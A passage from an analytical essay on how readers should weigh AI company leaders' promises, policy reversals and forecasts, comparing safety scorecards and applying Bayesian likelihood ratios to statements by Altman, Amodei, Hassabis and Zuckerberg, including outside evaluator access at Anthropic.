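The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, relies on expert judgment instead. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. They read public documents and, for five of the companies, answers to a survey. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Four companies appear in both studies:

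| Company | White House tests passed, end of 2024 | Safety index, summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google (its DeepMind lab in the index) | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |

The index also lists OpenAI's grade as C+ in one place, but the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 for a C+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

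According to the index, all four companies in the table have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Anthropic was therefore not alone in retreating, though some reviewers blamed its retreat for undermining everyone else's frameworks. The index also calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" and concludes that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match the companies' commercial conduct and lobbying.

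That conclusion is directly relevant to reading a vision essay, but it rests on the judgment of a few people whose individual grades are confidential. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report. It also campaigns for limits on AI. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Companies therefore score higher on that indicator if they agree with the institute.

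The grades also measure general safety practices, not whether companies kept their promises. Anthropic came first despite dropping its promise to pause, while Mistral, which had promised much less, came last. Both scorecards rank OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google, and Google ahead of Meta. But companies also score higher on both for publishing a lot, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

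### Policy positions

A leader who asks for a law can later change his mind without breaking a promise, so the test is whether he still asks for it and, if not, why he stopped.

| Date and speaker | Exact words | Test | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Altman | "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" | Does he still want companies to need approval? | No, he had reversed this by May 2025 |
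| May 2025, Altman | Requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" | Does he still oppose it? | He did in June 2026; reports of his later position differ |
| June 2026, Amodei | "It is time to go beyond transparency" | Has he kept asking for mandatory testing? | Yes, he asked again in July 2026 |

Altman made both of his statements to Senate committees. Even in 2023, OpenAI's lobbying didn't match his request for licensing. A month after he made it, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose models like its own as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, and argued that such rules should come from Washington. When Altman testified again in 2025, he stressed competition with China and asked for rules that wouldn't slow American companies down. In April 2026, Goldman reported, he said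 superintelligence called for a "New Deal", so he still wanted government action, but he no longer wanted companies to need the government's permission.

Amodei moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to remove parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state penalize a company before any harm occurred. After lawmakers amended the bill, he wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that nobody had known in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a strict law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. He wrote that the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had since removed that doubt.

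### A change of mind or a change of interest?

Both leaders can cite new facts, and their companies' commercial situations also changed. In 2023 OpenAI was clearly ahead, so licensing might have protected its lead. By 2025 it had strong competitors and could lose customers by delaying a release. In June 2026 Anthropic had one of the best models and a lot of experience with testing, so mandatory tests would probably have been less of a burden for it than for most of its rivals.

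A leader's change of position is more credible if he said beforehand what would change his mind. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that rules should stay limited while evidence came in, and five months later he said that it had. This counts in his favor, although he decided for himself when the evidence was sufficient, and his main example was his own company's product. Altman also named a condition when he told senators in 2023 that a model able to help create new biological agents would be a good threshold for licensing. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices make known biological weapons. The danger he had described was getting closer when he turned against approvals, so a reassessment of that danger can't explain the change.

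If a leader's stated reason is sincere, their later actions should also fit it. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it blamed a collective action problem, in which each company would be safer if all slowed down but none can risk going first. Williams and Freund replied that this reasoning should lead Anthropic to push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Amodei did so in June. If Google's explanation is sincere, the company should work more with democratic governments, but it would also do that if it simply wanted military contracts, so its later conduct can't distinguish between the two motives.

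On this evidence, Altman's reversal seems better explained by a change in his interests, and Amodei's by a change in his beliefs. Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause looks worse than Amodei's change of position on regulation, because anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might race ahead, and Anthropic presented the commitment as unilateral anyway. The main change by 2026 was that Anthropic had more to lose by pausing.

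### Forecasts

Forecasts of capability are about what AI systems can do, while forecasts of social effect also depend on how people use those systems, which takes longer to develop and is harder to measure.

| Date and speaker | Exact words | Kind | Test | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, Zuckerberg | From 2025, "we expect future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry" | Capability | Did a Llama model lead in 2025? | No |
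| October 2024, Amodei | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | Capability | Do models meet his definition? | Partly; "could" can't fail |
| June 2025, Altman | 2026 will likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" | Capability | Did AI make real discoveries in 2026? | Yes |
| June 2025, Altman | 2027 may bring "robots that can do tasks in the real world" | Capability | Are such robots at work by the end of 2027? | Not due |
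| March 2025, Amodei | In three to six months, AI will be "writing 90% of the code" | Mostly social effect | Was this true of new code in general by September 2025? | No |
| March 2025, Amodei | In 12 months, AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | Mostly social effect | Was this true by March 2026? | No, though he said "may" |
| October 2024, Amodei | AI will compress "50-100 years" of progress in biology "into 5-10 years" | Social effect | Has medicine advanced that much? | Not due before late 2031 |
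| June 2025, Altman | Intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s | Social effect | Are both cheap and plentiful? | Not due |

Altman's forecast that AI would produce novel insights came true. In 2026, AI systems helped solve open mathematical problems, including several posed by Paul Erdős.

But the forecast was also easy to make. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, had found a new way to multiply certain matrices in May 2025, a month before Altman's essay. Altman also predicted much less than AI achieved in mathematics in 2026, so he doesn't deserve full credit for foreseeing those results. And he was partly forecasting his own company's work, and he knew more about its plans than his readers did.

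In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei defined powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. His examples of what it could do included proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels, and working alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Models now clearly can prove unsolved theorems, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their novels are harder to judge. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if progress continued for "only a year or two longer", so by his own account it hadn't yet arrived.

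Amodei's forecast about code was bolder and did worse. He made it in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and didn't limit it to AI companies. In October 2025, after the six months were up, Google said AI was generating nearly half of its code. Most companies had adopted the tools more slowly. That same month, Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic. In June 2026, fifteen months after the forecast, he wrote that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies", which is a narrower claim and possibly a lower share. He seems to have judged the models' abilities fairly well but assumed that everyone would use them as his own staff did.

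Nobody can yet judge the most ambitious forecasts in *Machines of Loving Grace*, such as the defeat of most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan. Amodei set their deadlines five to ten years after the arrival of powerful AI, not after the essay's publication. Even if powerful AI had arrived at the end of 2026, the first deadline would fall in late 2031. If it arrives in 2028, the last will fall in 2038. Readers will be able to dispute when powerful AI arrived as well as whether the forecasts came true.

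Faster work by scientists wouldn't settle the matter either. Altman wrote in June 2025 that scientists already reported that AI made them two or three times more productive, but time saved doesn't measure discoveries. A biologist who gets ideas twice as fast may still have to wait as long for each experiment. Amodei expected this kind of bottleneck, which is one reason he predicted decades of progress in five to ten years rather than overnight.

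### How the choice of items tilts the result

These tables contain statements that people remember, and people tend to remember a promise because a company broke it. The first four promises were all later changed, reinterpreted or interrupted. A list that started with Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards would have made the industry look better.

The leaders' score depends as much on how their forecasts are counted as on which ones are included. Four forecasts have passed their dates with a clear result, and only Altman's forecast about novel insights was right, for a score of 25 percent. A more generous reader could merge Amodei's two forecasts about code into one and count it as correct because it came true at Anthropic, which would make two out of three right. The rule at the start of this section excludes that reading because Amodei didn't mention Anthropic when he made the forecast. By the same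 rule, OpenAI can't count all its safety work toward a pledge about superintelligence.

Counting broken promises also penalizes companies that make many promises. Anthropic publishes every version of its policy and lists its own lapses, which gives critics plenty of material. xAI has broken fewer promises about pausing partly because it made fewer, but it got an F from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. This section also leaves out leaders who publish fewer essays, such as Musk. He said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years, which is another forecast that is hard to score.

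The best protection against this bias is to choose the items before knowing how they turn out, for instance by taking every checkable promise in an essay on the day it appears. For Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, that means all eight promises that outsiders can check, including the duller ones about water.

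## How far should a reader change their mind after an essay?

Usually only a little, because companies that will keep their promises and companies that won't tend to publish similar essays. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, turns "a little" into a number. It is easiest to use with odds. A 50 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and a 75 percent chance is the same as odds of 3 to 1. The reader multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the new evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

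odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company would keep a costly safety promise, such as one to delay a profitable model. The company's leader then publishes a thoughtful essay about safety. The reader guesses that 80 percent of committed companies would publish such an essay, and that 60 percent of uncommitted ones would too. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, so the odds rise from 1 to 1.33 and the probability rises to 1.33/2.33, or 57 percent.

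Now suppose the company lets outsiders publish unwelcome findings about its models, and that 50 percent of committed companies would do this but only 10 percent of uncommitted ones would. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the reader's confidence that the company is committed rises from 50 to about 83 percent.

| What the reader sees | Committed companies | Uncommitted companies | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
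|---|---|---|---|---|
| An essay | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
| No essay | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 33% |
| The costly act | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| No costly act | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 36% |

In this example, an essay raises the reader's confidence by only 7 points, while the absence of one lowers it by 17. A missing statement changes confidence more than a published one when most companies would make the statement.

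The percentages are guesses, so other values are worth trying. If 75 percent of uncommitted companies would publish the essay, the reader's confidence rises only to 52 percent. If 40 percent would, it rises to 67 percent, still well below the figure for the costly act. Most readers ask how likely a sincere leader would be to write the essay but tend to forget to ask the same about an insincere one.

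A reader who sees three similar essays should multiply the odds by 1.33 three times, reaching 70 percent, only if each essay is separate evidence. If a company that publishes one essay would publish the other two whatever its intentions, the reader should stay at 57 percent.

Readers can also overcount the evidence when leaders of several companies agree. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei and Pachocki both wrote about slowing AI development in September 2026, and that Altman and Musk responded favorably to Amodei's proposal. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called such agreement between the major labs rare. But the leaders knew about the same break-in at Hugging Face and were partly answering one another, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Similarly, the 1,224 signatures that thezvi counted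 on the AI workers' letter are not 1,224 independent observations, since people at the same few companies share information and persuade each other.

### Six steps for one sentence

An essay contains too many kinds of statement for a single likelihood ratio, so a reader should take one sentence at a time.

1. **Isolate the sentence.** Copy its exact words, including "may", "some" and "as needed".
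2. **Name the hypothesis it bears on.** "Anthropic is trustworthy" is too broad. "Outside evaluators will still have access next September" is narrow enough to be wrong.
3. **Choose a starting rate from comparable promises.** Look at how often companies kept promises of the same kind, before considering how convincing this leader sounds.
4. **Ask who else would have said it.** If a company with the opposite intentions would have written the same sentence, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.
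5. **Look for a price.** Work out what the company loses if it breaks its word, and whether a careless company would lose more than a careful one.
6. **Set a date and a test.** Write down now what would count as failure, because it is tempting to reinterpret a promise later.

In the third step, a reader can mistakenly count the promise twice. Every company in the emissions study had set a target, and about 61 percent reported meeting theirs. That rate already takes account of the promise, so a reader who starts at 61 percent shouldn't raise the estimate because the company made one. Only features that most of the comparable promises lacked, such as an unusually large sacrifice, should change the estimate.

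### A promise from Anthropic

In one sentence of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei commits to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The hypothesis is that a team will still have such access in September 2027 and will be free to publish findings Anthropic dislikes.

A reader might reasonably start with a 60 percent chance that Anthropic will give evaluators access. The emissions study suggests a rate of about 61 percent, and the average AI company passed 53 percent of the tests based on its White House commitments. Anthropic also promised a pause and then dropped it, but giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing.

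Many other companies would have made a promise similar to Amodei's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that signers of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Amodei's promise is unusual in the depth of access it gives evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators have company equipment and workspace, though Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

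The promise also looks less bold given when the work began. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff had started work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before the essay. Amodei was partly describing something that already existed, which makes the promise more likely to last but reveals less about what Anthropic would give up.

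Karpf doubts that the arrangement will work. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept those supervisors only because the government requires them. He also argues that the evaluators won't be independent if Anthropic's investors pay them, and that they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, which addresses his concern about who pays the evaluators, but they could still apply for jobs there later.

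How much a company gives up by keeping the promise depends mostly on what evaluators may publish, and METR's first reports provide some evidence about that. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the missing details could help other AI developers. Outsiders can't check that reason, although METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

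Anthropic let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company that wanted evaluators only for show would have been less willing to allow that in the weeks before its share sale. Suppose 60 percent of companies that will keep the promise would have allowed publication, compared with 30 percent of those that will break it. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the reader's confidence that Anthropic will keep the promise from 60 to 75 percent.

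A reader could test the promise by checking in mid-September 2027 whether an outside team still has access to internal tools and has published at least one criticism of Anthropic in the previous six months. If the team still has access but has published only praise, the reader should count the promise as half kept.

### A forecast from OpenAI

Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2027 may bring "robots that can do tasks in the real world". Taken literally, this was already true, since robots were welding cars and vacuuming floors. The reader therefore needs a harder test, such as whether by 31 December 2027 at least a thousand customers will be paying for a robot that does several different household or warehouse jobs without a person steering it remotely.

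Of the four forecasts by AI leaders that have come due with a clear result, only one was right. Robots also need factories, repairs and buyers, so 30 percent seems a fair starting probability for a forecast about them.

Almost any AI leader could have made this forecast, and a company that makes robots would have had even more reason to. Altman also loses very little if the forecast is wrong, because he said "may". So far, the reader has no good reason to move from 30 percent.

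His choice of words still carries a little information. In the previous sentence, about novel insights in 2026, he wrote "will likely". He had good reason to be enthusiastic about both years, so the weaker word suggests that he was less sure about robots, and a reader might lower the estimate to 25 percent. A large OpenAI contract for robot parts would justify raising it by much more.

### A request from Google DeepMind

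Hassabis has asked for an industry-funded body, overseen by the US government, to review the most capable models before release, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

Readers can easily confuse the hypothesis that such a body would make AI safer with the hypothesis that Google would support it even when it delayed one of Google's own models. Only the second depends on Hassabis's sincerity and his influence inside Google. The arguments for the first are equally good or bad whoever makes them.

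There is very little evidence on how often AI executives keep to their public positions. Amodei kept asking for mandatory tests after government intervention had hurt his company, while Altman came to oppose the licensing he had once proposed. These two cases suggest a low-confidence starting rate of 50 percent.

A company that wanted lenient rules might also have made this request. In the Taiwanese news report *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026), an executive at Tribeca Softtech expected the standards to reflect the interests of the regulated companies, because their representatives would dominate the working groups. He still preferred quick, imperfect standards to slow, perfect ones. An analyst at the research firm Gartner thought self-regulation would not work for companies that have to put shareholders first.

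An executive at Acceligence was more hopeful, pointing to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators have reviewed one another's plants since the Three Mile Island accident. The comparison is partly apt, because an accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against all of them, and AI companies may come to see themselves in the same position. But nuclear operators also have a government regulator that can shut down a plant.

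If 70 percent of companies that would accept a delay would have made the request, and 55 percent of those that wouldn't accept one would have made it too, a reader who was 50 percent confident that the company would accept a delay should become 56 percent confident. So far, Hassabis has given up almost nothing by making the request. Google has taken part in voluntary government testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to 葉, but so have Microsoft and xAI.

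Google can take on the plan's burdens without a law, because the plan starts with voluntary reviews. By 14 July 2027, a year after the request, a reader can check whether Google has submitted a leading model for review 30 days before release and said so. If Congress is considering a bill by then, a better test is whether Google supports the version with a deadline and a penalty.

### Trusting too much

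Readers often fail to ask what a leader left out. Suppose a company has a quality score from 1 to 5, which it can reveal or withhold but can't falsify. A company with a 5 will reveal it. Readers should then assume that a silent company has a 4 or less, which gives a company with a 4 a reason to reveal its score too, and so on down the scale. In theory, only companies with a 1 have nothing to gain by revealing their score, so readers should assume that a silent company has a 1.

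*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this reasoning in a laboratory. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. How much senders withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

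Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay never mentioned advertising. Suppose a reader starts with a 50 percent chance that Meta's free AI agents will carry no ads. If 70 percent of companies planning an ad-free product would have announced that plan, and no company planning to sell ads would have claimed otherwise, the likelihood ratio for silence is 0.3. The reader's estimate should then fall to 23 percent, which is a bigger change than most people would make because of an omission.

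Readers can infer less from a leader's silence when something else explains it. Before Anthropic's public filing, Amodei couldn't have discussed the share sale in an essay. A leader may also not know the answer. The inference is strongest when the leader could easily have answered a question that readers were obviously going to ask.

Readers can also place too much trust in a leader who admits to a conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only from a distance. Advisers who had looked at the jar closely gave them suggestions, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. People didn't discount the biased advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure also made the advice worse. Cain and his coauthors argue that advisers who disclose a conflict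 feel morally licensed to exaggerate, and also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. If disclosure leads an adviser to add another $4 and the listener subtracts only $2, the listener ends up further from the truth than without the disclosure.

Economists and psychologists disagree about how general this result is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that other experiments found benefits from disclosure, but reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. The head of an AI company is more likely to believe his own optimistic estimate, so his readers get no such clear warning.

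Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's follow-up study, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. A reader can similarly compare a leader's claim with an outside estimate of the same quantity. General suspicion is a poor substitute because it doesn't tell the reader how much to discount the claim.

### Dismissing too much

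Karpf thinks nobody can read Amodei's September essay neutrally. Readers who consider him the good AI executive will find responsible leadership in it, and those who consider him a huckster will find more salesmanship. If that is right, both groups finish the essay with the opinion they started with. The skeptics are in effect assigning a likelihood ratio of 1 to every sentence, even those about facts Amodei is well placed to know.

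One of those facts was that AI progress had accelerated since about the summer, which Amodei attributed mainly to AI's help in building its successors. He was preparing to sell shares, so a skeptic had good reason to discount the claim.

METR then checked it with much better access than the skeptics had. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny.

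A skeptic who treated the claim as pure advertising was therefore wrong about the direction and probably about the cause. But Amodei wasn't right about everything. The acceleration METR measured began in late 2025, well before the summer, and factors other than AI probably contributed to it at first. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate, which gives less support to Amodei's suggestion that the same thing was happening across the industry.

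Anthropic was more restrained than its chief executive. In its public risk report for August, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it was less certain and called a factor above 2 plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A reader who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate would have adjusted the public figure in the wrong direction. Anthropic may have had an interest in reporting a low number, since a higher one would have raised the question of whether its models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

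Before discounting a claim because the executive has an interest in it, the reader has to work out whether that interest would lead the executive to overstate or understate that particular claim to that particular audience.

### Weak evidence of conduct, better evidence of other things

The same essay can have a likelihood ratio near 1 for one hypothesis and a much higher one for another. Amodei's essay is barely evidence about whether Anthropic would slow down alone, because he made any slowdown depend on other companies. It could be stronger evidence that Anthropic expects AI to become much more dangerous within a year. If 90 percent of companies that expected this would publish such a warning, and 30 percent of companies that didn't expect it would too, the ratio is 3, and a reader who started at 50 percent should move to 75 percent.

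Knowing what a company expects is useful even to someone who distrusts its motives. Suppose Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents leads a hospital's head of security to raise the probability she gives an internet takeover from 2 to 4 percent. The forecast should change her plans more than her opinion of Anthropic. She still considers a takeover very unlikely, but the expected damage has doubled, which might justify buying an offline backup system.

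An essay also gives people something to hold a company to. Karpf predicts that Anthropic will revise its proposals when they get in its way. Because Amodei published them, reporters could compare the revised version with the original, and employees could quote his words in an internal argument. This can make a company a little more likely to keep a promise, even one its leader made insincerely, unless the promise is too vague to contradict.

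### What should count for more than another essay

Even the best essay is one more statement from the same sender. The following observations are usually better evidence of what a company will do:

- **Spending on the thing promised.** One published figure a year for the computing power used in alignment research would have settled most of the argument about OpenAI's 20 percent pledge.
- **Lobbying records.** Companies that lobby the US government file quarterly reports on the bills they discussed and the money they spent. The reports don't have to include which side a company took, so a reader also needs its testimony, its letters to legislators and the positions of trade groups it pays for.
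- **Contract terms.** Anthropic's refusal to accept "any lawful use" in a Pentagon contract was more informative than its general statements about military AI. Terms can also count against a promise, as minimum payments for computing power do.
- **Outside audits, with their conditions.** For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its findings under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. An audit is more informative when the company can't change the conclusions and the auditors can report any cuts, as METR could in its November assessment.
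- **Releases that a company delays while competitors sell equivalent models.** The loss is large and visible to investors, and a careless company has little reason to accept it.
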